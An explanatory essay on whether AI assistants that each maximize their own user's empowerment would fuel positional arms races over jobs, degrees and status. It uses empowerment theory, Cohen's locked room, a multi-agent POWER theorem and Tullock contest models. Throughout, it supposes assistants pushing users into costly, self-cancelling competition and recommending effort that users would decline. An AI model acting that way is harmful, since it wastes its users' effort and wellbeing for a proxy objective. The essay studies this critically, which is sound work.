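# Positional arms races among people whose AI assistants each maximize their own user's empowerment

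## What are empowerment-maximizing assistants and positional goods?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system whose objective is to widen the range of futures its user can bring about. It leaves the choice among those futures to the user and doesn't try to work out which one they want. The more common approach to AI assistance is to infer what the user wants and then help them get it.

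A positional good is a good whose value to its holder depends at least partly on how much of it the holder has compared with others. A degree, for example, helps its owner get a job partly because other applicants lack one. The concept comes from economics, while empowerment comes from research on artificial life and robotics. Degrees, savings and status widen a person's options partly by putting that person ahead of others. If millions of people had assistants that each maximized their own user's empowerment, each assistant might help its user pursue these same goods. The result would be a positional arms race, in which each person gains by doing more than the others, so everyone does more and relative positions stay much the same.

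### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment is a numerical measure of preparedness. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) suggest that people value being prepared, without checking each option against a goal. For example, most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house.

The definition comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who borrowed it from the mathematics of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a message sent and the agent's later situation as the message received. Mutual information is how much one tells an observer about the other. Take the observer's uncertainty about where a person will end up, and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can reach, over all the ways the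 person might choose actions:

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits. (Strictly, S′ is the later state as the agent's own senses register it, so control that a person can never perceive does not count.)

When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone in a corridor with four unlocked rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A key that opens four more rooms raises this to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each doubling of the reachable states adds one bit, so going from four rooms to eight adds as much empowerment as going from a thousand to two thousand.

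Chance lowers empowerment. A person who can always reach whichever of two rooms they choose has one bit of empowerment. If a faulty lift takes them to the wrong room one time in ten, they have about 0.53 bits. If it does so half the time, they have none, even though they still visit both rooms.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, so someone who never leaves the corridor still has all three bits. It does not account for which futures are worth having. In one of the grid worlds that Klyubin and colleagues built, an agent that can reach 61 cells in five steps has 5.93 bits. Adding a pushable box nearby raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position now counts as part of the outcome, whether or not anyone wants the box moved.

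### Why leave the user's goals out?

The main alternative to empowerment maximization is the assistance game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), in which the assistant starts out uncertain about what a person values and learns it from interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this works only if a true utility function exists and the assistant can identify it. People's goals change, and the same behavior is often consistent with several goals.

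Another, more practical complaint comes from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which describes a programmer who accepts a large block of suggested code and then spends time fixing the one assumption the assistant got wrong. Clarifying questions would help but would constantly interrupt the user, and human ratings are expensive to collect. The paper also cites the danger that a system trained on people's preferences learns to manipulate them. An assistant that only increases the user's control doesn't need to guess the user's purpose.

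Du and colleagues tried this in *AvE* (2020), estimating a person's empowerment from simulated runs of random actions. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used the number of choices open to the person, which is easier to compute. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate empowerment and compared it with the 2020 method. On the easiest task, in a grid world full of obstacles, the two methods eventually did about equally well. On the harder grids, the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random, and the new one did much better than both. This newer work mostly uses "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum from the formula and takes the mutual information under the person's actual behavior.

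Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their procedure picks a point in a human-written program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that is predictable enough, then stop. An obvious next line carries almost no information about where the program is going, so the assistant should write the boilerplate and return control at the first real decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. These results are encouraging for a coding tool, but the study was small, and predictable text is a rather distant proxy for the number of futures open to a person.

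Ellis and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and, to their knowledge, the first to train language-model agents on this principle. None of these papers mentions a commercial product trained this way. A society in which everyone has such an assistant is therefore still hypothetical, although a method for training such assistants has been demonstrated.

In the newest work, researchers question whether bits are the right thing to maximize. Heitzig and Potham would instead count the goals a person can attain, whatever those goals are, and combine many people's power into a single number. For one person with *k* goals to choose from, each attainable for certain, this measure is also log₂ *k*, so the corridor still scores two bits and then three. The measures differ in messier settings. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic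 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that a high capacity to attain goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any capacity to attain goals. As with the pushable box, an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface that gives the user wide influence over things they do not care about to one that would let them reach every goal they might hold.

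### Goods whose value depends on other people

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the meaning from his examples, which include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch contrasted them with the "material economy", where rising productivity keeps increasing the output of goods such as washing machines.

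In 2006, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift redefined positional goods in terms of value rather than supply. They call a good positional when its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Their main example is education, and they also include legal representation and political influence. The wording at the start of this section is close to theirs.

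The worry about assistants depends on both notions, and Tyssedal explains how they fit together. If three attractive jobs are open and many people apply, the three most qualified applicants get them. The jobs are positional in Hirsch's sense because there are only three. The qualification is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense because it works by ranking its holder above other applicants. When more people qualify, there are still three jobs, but getting one takes more education, which Hirsch described as a lengthening obstacle course.

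Economists often use a different definition, from Robert Frank, in which a good is positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, as with suits or houses. According to Tyssedal, one of Hirsch's central insights is that positional competition doesn't require envy or vanity, because a fixed supply is enough to make people compete for things they want for their own sake. On Hirsch's account, then, an assistant that only counts reachable futures could compete for positional goods even though it has no envy to act on.

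Some goods are purely positional. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls them "position-defined" because having one is the same as holding a certain rank, such as first place in a race. A place in the top tenth of incomes is also position-defined, since one person in ten has it whatever anybody does. Education and wealth are only "position-sensitive" in Cass's terms, because the link between rank and value depends on circumstances, such as how employers hire. They are also only partly positional. Harry Brighouse's post *More on Positional Goods* (2004) notes that a good can have positional and non-positional value at once. Schooling, for example, both ranks people and teaches them. Donald Hirsch makes a similar point in *Note Biografiche*, looking back on his father's book after 25 years. He argues that education is not zero-sum if a broadly educated workforce is more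 productive, though employers may still use qualifications as a filter well past the point where they indicate anything about an applicant.

Freiman (2013), in *Priority and position*, goes further and denies that education is positional at all, even as a means to a job. Freiman's model of a truly positional good is the starting gate in a race. If every gate moves forward by the same distance, no runner's chances improve. Education differs, Freiman argues, because growth can create more and better jobs for the less educated without changing their rank. Cass accepts that growth can do this but adds that the supply of job opportunities may remain fixed in actual societies for the foreseeable future. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends on how quickly good jobs multiply when qualifications do, and over what period.

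### A race between two people

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same job, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. If they are equally qualified, each has an even chance, worth 5 on average. Either can study for an extra certificate, but the effort subtracts 3 from that person's payoff. If only one of them has the certificate, that person gets the job. Each cell gives Ana's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben does not study | Ben studies |
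|---|---|---|
| **Ana does not study** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ana studies** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana does better by studying whether or not Ben studies (7 against 5 if he doesn't, 2 against 0 if he does). Ben faces the same payoffs, so both study. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Each has the same even chance as if neither had studied, but is 3 worse off.

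This is the purely positional case. If the certificate also teaches its holder something worth *t*, whatever the other person does, and costs *c*, both people still study as long as *c* is less than *t* + 5. Together they are worse off than if neither had studied only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *c* at 3 and *t* at 1, each ends up with 3, less than the 5 they started with, so the race is wasteful. With *t* at 4, each ends up with 6, so it is not. Whether competing for a partly positional good is wasteful therefore depends on how much of its value is positional.

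Ana's assistant reads down a column of the table, taking Ben's behavior as given and asking what Ana could do. This yields her individually measured options. Her realized options are what she can do given what Ben is doing at the same time, and if Ben's assistant has reasoned the same way, Ana is in the bottom right-hand cell. Empowerment counts futures and leaves out effort, so the cost of 3 counts against studying only where it closes off other futures, as lost time or money would. Tedium alone does not count, so the assistant could plausibly recommend a certificate that a tired human would have declined.

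### The four claims

The full argument that such assistants would produce a wasteful race is a chain of four claims:

1. The assistant pursues positional goods on its user's behalf.
2. Gains measured one person at a time cancel when everyone gets them.
3. Effort rises anyway.
4. Well-being does not rise.

The idea that the assistant would pursue such goods has support from the beginning of the field. Klyubin and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that someone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, used a chimpanzee's social rank and a person's bank balance as motivating examples. But the experiments used grids, a maze and a signal source, with no rivals. Coding assistants in 2025 write boilerplate, and the claim that an assistant would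 steer its user toward a second degree is a prediction about systems that plan over years and have some model of the labor market.

Gains cancel completely only for purely positional goods. Schooling leaves some gain, the *t* in the example, and it leaves more if the number of good jobs grows along with qualifications. The rise in effort depends on the rules of the competition as well as the prize. If a lottery decided who got the job, Ana and Ben would have no reason to study for it. Hirsch described this race in 1976, before anyone proposed the assistants, so the question is how much the assistants would add to it.

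Well-being is somewhat separate from the other three. The formula for empowerment doesn't include how anyone feels, so everyone's realized options could double, a gain of one bit of empowerment each, and people might be no happier. They could also stay at the same rank and enjoy trying to rise.

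## Why can everyone's options grow when measured singly but not when measured together?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key on the floor, nearer to some of them than to others. Whoever carries the key to the door can get out, but a jailer has rigged the door to open just wide enough for one person and then shut permanently. In Cohen's example, nobody tries to take the key.

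Each of the ten seems free to leave, since the key is there and nobody stands in the way. But no two of them can both leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, because each person is free to leave only as long as none of the others does. He was responding to defenders of capitalism who argued that any worker could leave the working class. Cohen answered that this might be true of every individual worker even though the class as a whole could not leave.

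Suppose each of the ten prisoners has an assistant that assumes the other nine will go on sitting still. Each assistant would count leaving the room among its user's reachable futures. Adding up these separate measurements gives ten exits, but only one of the ten people can leave.

### Can a count of individual freedom handle the room?

People who compare how free two societies are usually add up the freedom of the individuals in each, an approach the philosopher Andreas Schmidt calls Individualism. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (Schmidt, 2020) compares Cohen's room with a second one, where the door stays open and all ten people can walk out in turn. People in the second room are plainly freer. Yet if nobody leaves either room, every person in both could have left, so adding up their freedom gives the same total. Either it is a mistake to add up individual freedom this way, or the account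 of what makes one person free is wrong.

Schmidt still adds up individuals' freedom, mainly because freedom matters for what it does for individuals. Liberals have also long distrusted talk of a group's freedom, which a state can use to justify restricting the group's members. Counting group freedoms also requires a rule for which groups to include, since one person may belong to a class, a religious community, a crowd of hip-hop fans and the set of all people with the same surname.

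Schmidt therefore changes the account of individual freedom, turning to the republican theory, whose best-known modern version is Philip Pettit's. On this theory, people are less free whenever somebody else has unchecked power over their options, even if that power goes unused. A slave with a kind master is still not free. In Cohen's room, each prisoner can take away everyone else's freedom by walking out. Any of the others could prevent this by leaving first, but that would lock up nine people, and Schmidt argues that control is not worth much if using it requires such a serious wrong. Once somebody has left, those who remain have no control at all. Each prisoner in Cohen's room is therefore less free than each person in the open one, so adding up individual freedom now ranks the rooms correctly.

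A simpler repair would be to count people as free to do something only if all of them could do it at once, but an assistant that applied this test would ignore many options that are useful to its user. John Gray objected that telephone subscribers aren't unfree just because the network couldn't carry all their calls at the same moment. The test would also imply that nobody is free to withdraw their savings, since a bank usually can't pay out every depositor on one day.

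Matthew Kramer offers a subtler measure, which counts the combinations of things a person can do and gives more weight to the better ones. Leaving without trapping anyone is better than leaving and trapping nine people, so Cohen's prisoners are less free by this measure. Schmidt tests it with another room, where nine of the prisoners are felons. If one person leaves, the door will hold each remaining felon for exactly the sentence they deserve. The tenth prisoner is innocent but must wait two hours before being allowed to leave, and would be locked in for life if someone else left first. The innocent prisoner would do nothing wrong by leaving, so there is no loss of freedom by Kramer's measure. But for those two hours, the other nine determine whether the prisoner is locked in for life.

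Schmidt's answer seems right for a room in which nobody moves, but it helps less with empowerment, because domination concerns what others could do, while empowerment depends on what they are likely to do. If the other nine people are certain to sit still, the tenth has full control over whether to leave, and the formula shows no loss. Some liberal critics of the republican theory similarly account for domination through the probability that it leads to interference. In a positional arms race, however, people do try to get the key, so a measure based on probabilities shows substantial losses.

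### The room in bits

Neither Cohen nor Schmidt used bits, so this calculation is original. It includes only two futures for each person, inside and outside. If the other nine don't move, a person can reach either one with certainty and has 1 bit of empowerment.

Now let all ten reach for the key with equal chances. Someone who stays put remains inside. Someone who tries gets out with probability *s*, here one in ten, and otherwise ends up inside just like a person who never tried. Information theorists call this arrangement a Z-channel. Its capacity, from a formula in *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) rewritten in terms of *s*, is:

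E = log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1 − s)/s))

When *s* is 0.1, the term after the 1 is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, so E is about 0.055 bits. The chance of success has fallen by 90% and empowerment by almost 95%. Empowerment falls further because finding a person inside no longer shows whether they tried to leave.

Suppose one prisoner now gets an assistant that doubles their weight in the scramble, perhaps by coaching them to move faster. It is as if that prisoner held two of eleven lottery tickets.

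| Situation | Chance that a try succeeds | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else tries | 1 | 1 |
| All ten try | 1/10 | 0.055 |
| All ten try, one has an assistant | 2/11 for that person, 1/11 for each other | 0.10 for that person, 0.050 for each other |
| All ten try, all have assistants | 2/20 | 0.055 |

The first assistant nearly doubles its user's empowerment, a gain of 0.048 bits. The other nine people each lose a little, about 0.046 bits in total. Once all ten have assistants, everyone is back at 0.055 bits. Anyone who then gave up their assistant would be worse off, with one ticket in nineteen and 0.028 bits, about half of what the others have.

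Which row an assistant calculates depends on what it assumes other people will do, and the definition of empowerment does not specify that assumption. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains that the calculation varies the person's actions while holding fixed the probabilities that link those actions to outcomes. Those probabilities depend partly on other people's behavior. For the same person in the same room, an assistant will therefore report 1 bit if it expects the other nine people to sit still, but 0.055 bits if it expects a scramble.

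Yang and colleagues use fixed policies for the user and the bystander in their gridworld experiments, and state that theirs is not an equilibrium analysis. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) do look for an equilibrium in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat other agents' actions as noise that interferes with each agent's control, and adjust each agent's mix of actions in turn until the mixes stop changing.

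In Cohen's room, this method has each person reach for the key about 38% of the time. Each attempt then succeeds about 26% of the time, and each person has about 0.15 bits of empowerment. That is more than in a full scramble but far less than the 1 bit each would have if the others sat still. Doubling everyone's weight makes no difference here either.

We can also measure the ten people as one group. In the open room, each person can stay or leave regardless of what the others do, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. In Cohen's room, the group can bring about only eleven outcomes (nobody leaves, or one of the ten does), and log₂ 11 is about 3.46 bits. If we measure each person separately while the others stay put, the sum is 10 bits in both rooms. The 6.54-bit difference between that sum and the group's total in Cohen's room is a reasonable measure of what Cohen meant by collective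 unfreedom.

### A theorem about power

The pattern in the room is an instance of something more general, at least for one measure of power. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner proved the general version in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Their measure, which they write in capitals, scores people's options by how well those options serve the goals they might have. A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get, averaged over possible goals, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed:

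POWERᵢ(σ) = E[ maxₐ fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) ], averaged over the goals t

Here σ stands for everyone's strategies and σ₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player *i*, while fᵢ is the reward player *i* can expect from action *a* when pursuing goal *t*. Because σ₋ᵢ stays fixed while the player looks for the best action, POWER measures each player's options singly.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* whatever happens. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and it adds up to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

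1. Whatever a player's goal, the best available action yields at least as much as what the player actually does. A player's POWER is therefore at least as large as the reward the player can actually expect.
2. This holds for every player, so total POWER is at least as large as the total reward that all the players can actually expect.
3. Rewards add up to *c* in every outcome, so the total expected reward is *c*. Total POWER is therefore at least *c*.
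4. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making the best reply to the others, as at a Nash equilibrium.

Stavrianos and Turner illustrate this with chess, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and counting ties as wins for black, so the two players' scores always add up to *c* = 0. In a game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing the best reply to the other's actual strategy. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one of them can win. If each were already playing the best reply to the other, the total would be 0.

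Ana and Ben's competition for a job shows what happens to the extra POWER. If we ignore the effort of studying, their expected payoffs always add up to 10.

| Who studies | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only Ana | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When neither Ana nor Ben studies, each could be certain of getting the job by studying while the other did not. Measured singly, their options therefore add up to 20, although the job is worth only 10. The extra 10 is the sum of what each could gain by changing only their own behavior. It shrinks as they take those opportunities and reaches zero at the equilibrium.

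Ana's decision to study lowers Ben's POWER but does not raise her own, which already included the option of studying. Stavrianos made the same point in the discussion under the post, writing that playing better reduces opponents' POWER without changing the player's own.

Besides helping its user choose well among existing options, an assistant might add new ones, such as a second certificate that outranks the first. But as long as Ana or Ben gets the job and the job is worth 10, total POWER at any equilibrium of the enlarged game is still 10, even if both have more options. If only Ana has the new certificate, Ana's share rises and Ben's falls. If both have it, the shares can go back to 5 each.

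### Is the theorem obvious?

The first commenter under the post, adamShimi, found the result "pretty obvious". In a game with a fixed total, someone who plays better leaves less for the others, and the formal version seemed to adamShimi to add little.

Turner replied that it had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected POWER to add up to a constant under any strategies and did not at first believe Stavrianos's theorem, which allows the total to be higher. Turner had also first defined power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts. That is close to Schmidt's view of freedom, since neither depends on whether the others are actually hostile. The definition Turner and Stavrianos settled on depends heavily on what the others are doing. Turner also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as earlier results about single agents.

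The exchange partly changed the mind of adamShimi, a commenter who had read POWER as a measure of whether a player will win. It actually measures how well a player could do if nothing else changed. Players' chances of winning add up to a constant by definition, but their POWER does not, so several players can each have a great deal of it at once. The theorem is easy to prove, but a careful reader's initial confusion suggests that the two quantities are easy to mix up. An assistant trained to maximize its user's individually measured options would be maximizing something like POWER, while the user would probably care about something closer to the chance of winning.

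Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised the more serious worry that this measure gives a higher total power the worse everybody plays, even though a room full of bad chess players is not better off than a room full of good ones. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would make total power look constant when it really does vary. He saw nothing wrong with the original result, because bad play does leave openings for others to exploit.

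They did not settle the matter, but Kokotajlo's worry seems more important for judging assistants. A regulator who added up every user's POWER, or every user's empowerment in bits while the others stayed still, would get a high total exactly when people had not yet begun to compete. The total would then fall as they competed, even if nobody's actual prospects had changed.

### How far do gains cancel?

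The theorem covers POWER in constant-sum games and does not carry over directly to bits, which can cancel more completely. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) analyzed two agents acting simultaneously on one environment. In one of their cases, the outcome depends only on whether the two actions match, as with a hallway light that has a switch at each end.

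If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana has full control of the light, which is 1 bit. Ben has the same if Ana leaves hers alone. Together they still have only 1 bit, because the light can only be on or off. If Ben flips his switch at random, Ana has no control. If both flip at random, neither has any, so there is no fixed total *c* for them to share.

People lose less control in other arrangements. Suppose two people can each add one coin or none to a jar, and both see only how many coins are in it. Each would have 1 bit of control if the other's choice were known. Those add up to 2 bits, but when the two act independently they have only 1.5 bits between them, a quarter less. If they coordinate their choices, the total rises to about 1.58 bits. If each person instead has a separate light with its own switch, they have the full 2 bits.

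Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents in a corridor where they could not occupy the same tile. Each could step left, step right or stay put. When the agents started with two tiles between them, their combined empowerment was about 3.17 bits, the same as for two agents in separate corridors. It fell to 2.92 bits with one tile between them and to 2.5 when they started side by side. The agents had the same actions available in every case, so the loss came entirely from crowding.

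Agents who each want more empowerment might move apart instead of competing for the same space. Something like this happened in a simulation by Shah and colleagues, which gave 125 agents control over how they turned in a flock whose basic rule steers neighbors toward the same direction. One agent turning left did not leave fewer left turns for the others. Under the basic rule alone, the agents soon all faced the same way and their average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams heading in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

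In the other experiment, two agents each controlled the hinge of a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the tips. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright with high empowerment, though each usually had less than a dominant agent would have alone. So the same objective produced domination or cooperation depending on how evenly matched the agents were. Simulated pendulums and particles are very different from job applicants, but these experiments show that when agents each maximize their own empowerment, their gains do not always cancel out.

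Most of the goods in a person's life lie somewhere between Cohen's room and the flock. Stavrianos and Turner proved that power is scarce in constant-sum games, and Stavrianos conjectured that it is also scarce outside them. A commenter called Pattern pointed out that in ordinary life, unlike in a game, somebody can have a new idea that opens up options nobody had before.

If the door of the locked room let out five people and all ten tried to leave with equal chances, each would have 0.32 bits instead of 0.055. Each would have 0.76 bits if the door let out nine, and the full 1 bit if it let out all ten. These figures rise because more people can leave, and doubling everyone's weight in the scramble would not change them. How many degrees, houses and good jobs are available is an empirical question, and so is whether the supply grows as more people compete for them.

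## How much effort does the competition consume, and what would stop it?

When all ten prisoners in Cohen's room had assistants, each was exactly as likely to get out as before. Moving faster presumably tired them, but a measure in bits doesn't count that. Economists estimate how much effort such contests consume with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which people spend money or effort to raise their chance of winning a fixed prize and the losers get nothing back.

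### The Tullock contest

Suppose *n* people compete for a prize worth *V*, and person *i* spends xᵢ. That person's chance of winning is:

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent *r* sets how strongly the result depends on effort. If *r* is 0, the winner is random, regardless of effort. If *r* is 1, each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket, as in the scramble for Cohen's door. If *r* is very high, whoever puts in the most effort almost always wins.

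Each person chooses the spending that maximizes V·pᵢ − xᵢ. When all the competitors are alike, the equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. Let S be the sum of everyone else's xʳ. One more unit of spending raises person *i*'s chance of winning by r·xᵢʳ⁻¹·S / (xᵢʳ + S)².
2. Spending more pays as long as V times this increase is greater than 1, the cost of the unit. People stop where the two are equal.
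3. If everyone spends the same amount *x*, then S = (n − 1)xʳ, and the condition becomes r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1.
4. Each person therefore spends x = r(n − 1)V / n².

Each competitor has a 1/*n* chance of winning and expects to net V/n − x. This is negative when *r* exceeds n/(n − 1), so the formula holds only up to that value. For larger *r*, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), competitors expect to net nothing, because their combined effort is on average worth as much as the prize.

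With a prize of 100,000, the formula gives these amounts:

| People | *r* | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4,500 | 45,000 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10/9 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 990 | 99,000 | 10 |

If all ten people agreed to spend nothing and draw lots, each would expect to net 10,000. If they compete at *r* = 1, each expects to net only 1,000, with the same chance of winning. With more competitors, each person spends less, but more is wasted in total.

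Real careers are usually a series of competitions, which may waste somewhat less effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort stays below the value of the prize in a broad class of contests with several rounds. The upper limit on effort gets closer to the prize's full value as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases.

### Does cheaper effort save anything?

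Suppose an hour of work on an application costs a person 100 in lost time and trouble. At *r* = 1, each of the ten people puts in 90 hours, at a cost of 9,000. If everyone gets an assistant that halves the cost of the same work to 50, each person does the equivalent of 180 hours, which still costs 9,000. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the general formula for equilibrium effort, r(n − 1)V / (n²c), where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. Multiplying effort by *c* gives spending, and *c* cancels out, so cheap help from AI does not save resources by itself.

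The outcome does depend on who has the assistant, as Corchón's formulas for competitors with different costs show. If only one of the ten people has an assistant that halves costs, that person wins 53% of the time and expects to net about 27,700, up from 1,000. The other nine expect about 280 each. Total spending falls to about 70,000, since the nine have less to gain from competing. Once everyone has an assistant, total spending returns to 90,000 and each person nets 1,000 again, so nobody is better off than before. Each person still has a strong reason to keep their assistant, because anyone who gave it up would do best to stop competing and net nothing, since even their first hour of work would cost more than it was worth.

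An assistant does more harm if it makes the outcome depend more on effort, for example by finding every opening and correcting every careless mistake, so that luck decides less. If *r* rises from 0.5 to 1, the waste in the example doubles from 45,000 to 90,000. The judges also affect how much effort improves a competitor's chances. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors who polish their papers for peer review, and how hard they compete depends on how much effort the reviewers make. AI makes polishing easier, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to shirk.

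An assistant could also increase waste by removing fatigue. People tire, so their tenth hour of work is usually harder than their first. If the cost of effort rises as effort to the power γ, n competitors together spend (1/γ)(n − 1)/n of the prize's value, according to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). With ten people and γ = 2, they spend 45%. If an assistant does the tiring part so that every hour is equally hard, γ falls to 1 and the share doubles to 90%. Making every hour half as hard would not change the share in this model.

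### When does cheaper effort help?

Cheaper effort saves resources if something limits how much of it people can use. If a rule allows each of the ten applicants only 40 hours, each spends 4,000 at 100 an hour and 2,000 at 50 an hour. Ana and Ben's certificate works the same way, because neither can get more than one. If an assistant lowers the certificate's cost from 3 to 1, both still study, but each ends up with 4 instead of 2 until somebody offers a second certificate.

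The other case is effort that produces something useful. Suppose each hour the applicants work also gives other people benefits worth 60, perhaps because the applicants write software that anyone can use. If an hour of work costs 100, they work 900 hours in total, which costs 90,000 and produces 54,000 for others. If an hour costs 50, they work 1,800 hours for the same 90,000, but others gain 108,000, so the competition is worth having. Corchón similarly says that a planner would stop a fight over a monopoly but might subsidize a research race.

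The competitors may get none of this gain. In Corchón's model, the prize can grow with total effort. If an hour costs 100 and adds 50 to the prize, each of the ten people works 180 hours, instead of the 90 they would work for a fixed prize. Each still nets 1,000, because the total cost of the extra hours equals the increase in the prize.

Much depends on which kind of effort becomes more productive. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) divides effort into creative effort, which requires private expertise, and "mechanistic" effort, which does not. In its model, AI makes only mechanistic effort more productive. If the extra hours go into rewording applications, outsiders probably gain very little from them.

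### Do people stop where the model predicts?

In the model, people stop adding effort when the extra effort would outweigh what it gains them. In laboratory experiments, they usually compete harder than that. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments in which people in equal positions spent money to win a prize. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and in some experiments people lost money on average.

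Part of the explanation seems to be that people like winning. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta offered participants a prize of zero, and more than 40% still paid to compete for it. People also make mistakes, and worse ones in larger groups. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, had people compete for a prize of 1,000 in groups of two, four and nine. The groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize. In small groups, people tended to adjust their spending in the direction that would earn them more, but in groups of nine they were as likely to adjust it the wrong way.

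A smaller budget reduced spending in another of Sheremeta's experiments, where the equilibrium was 22.5 per person. Participants who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Cheap AI labor may well act like a bigger budget, which would make overspending easier.

These are contests for small sums among strangers, so the 72% is not a forecast for careers. Still, people are poor at holding back, and an assistant that weighed what its user would give up against what they would gain might restrain them. Language models might be fairly good at this. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (May 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and in several kinds of game the models came closer to the Nash equilibrium. But the review found no published comparison in a Tullock contest.

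### An objective with no cost term

Effort reduces empowerment only when it removes options. In the multi-agent model of Shah and colleagues, each agent maximizes its own empowerment within a power budget, which limits how strongly it can act. Acting more strongly makes an agent's influence easier to distinguish from everyone else's, and the objective has no penalty for the power used. Each agent therefore does best by using its whole budget, whatever the others do.

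Shah and colleagues took this model from telecommunications, where engineers call it an interference channel. Two radio links share a frequency band, and each receiver picks up the other link's signal as noise. Leshem and Zehavi (2009) explain in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* that users who don't cooperate will all transmit at full power.

The following example is original. Suppose Ana and Ben each try to influence their own future, and each one's effort is noise to the other. With background noise of 1, each person's empowerment is:

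E = ½ log₂(1 + own effort / (1 + other's effort))

| Ana's effort | Ben's effort | Ana's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If Ana raises her effort from 1 to 10 while Ben stays at 1, she gains a full bit and he loses most of what he had. Ben then does better by matching her. Once both are at 10, each has 0.18 bits more than at the start, for ten times the effort. Both gain because greater effort drowns out the background noise, but another tenfold increase brings only 0.03 bits each, and however much they both add, neither can go above half a bit. The formula doesn't subtract anything for effort, so an assistant that maximizes it stops only when the budget runs out, whereas a person who wanted to save effort would stop at some point.

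### Can they get out of each other's way?

Ana and Ben could also divide the band, so that each puts all their effort into one half and neither disturbs the other. By Leshem and Zehavi's formula, each then gets ¼ log₂(1 + 2P) bits, where P is the effort. That is 0.40 bits each at an effort of 1, 1.10 at 10, and 1.91 at 100, the last of which is nearly four times what each gets by competing. In this example the division is stable even if both are selfish, because either would face more noise in the other's half.

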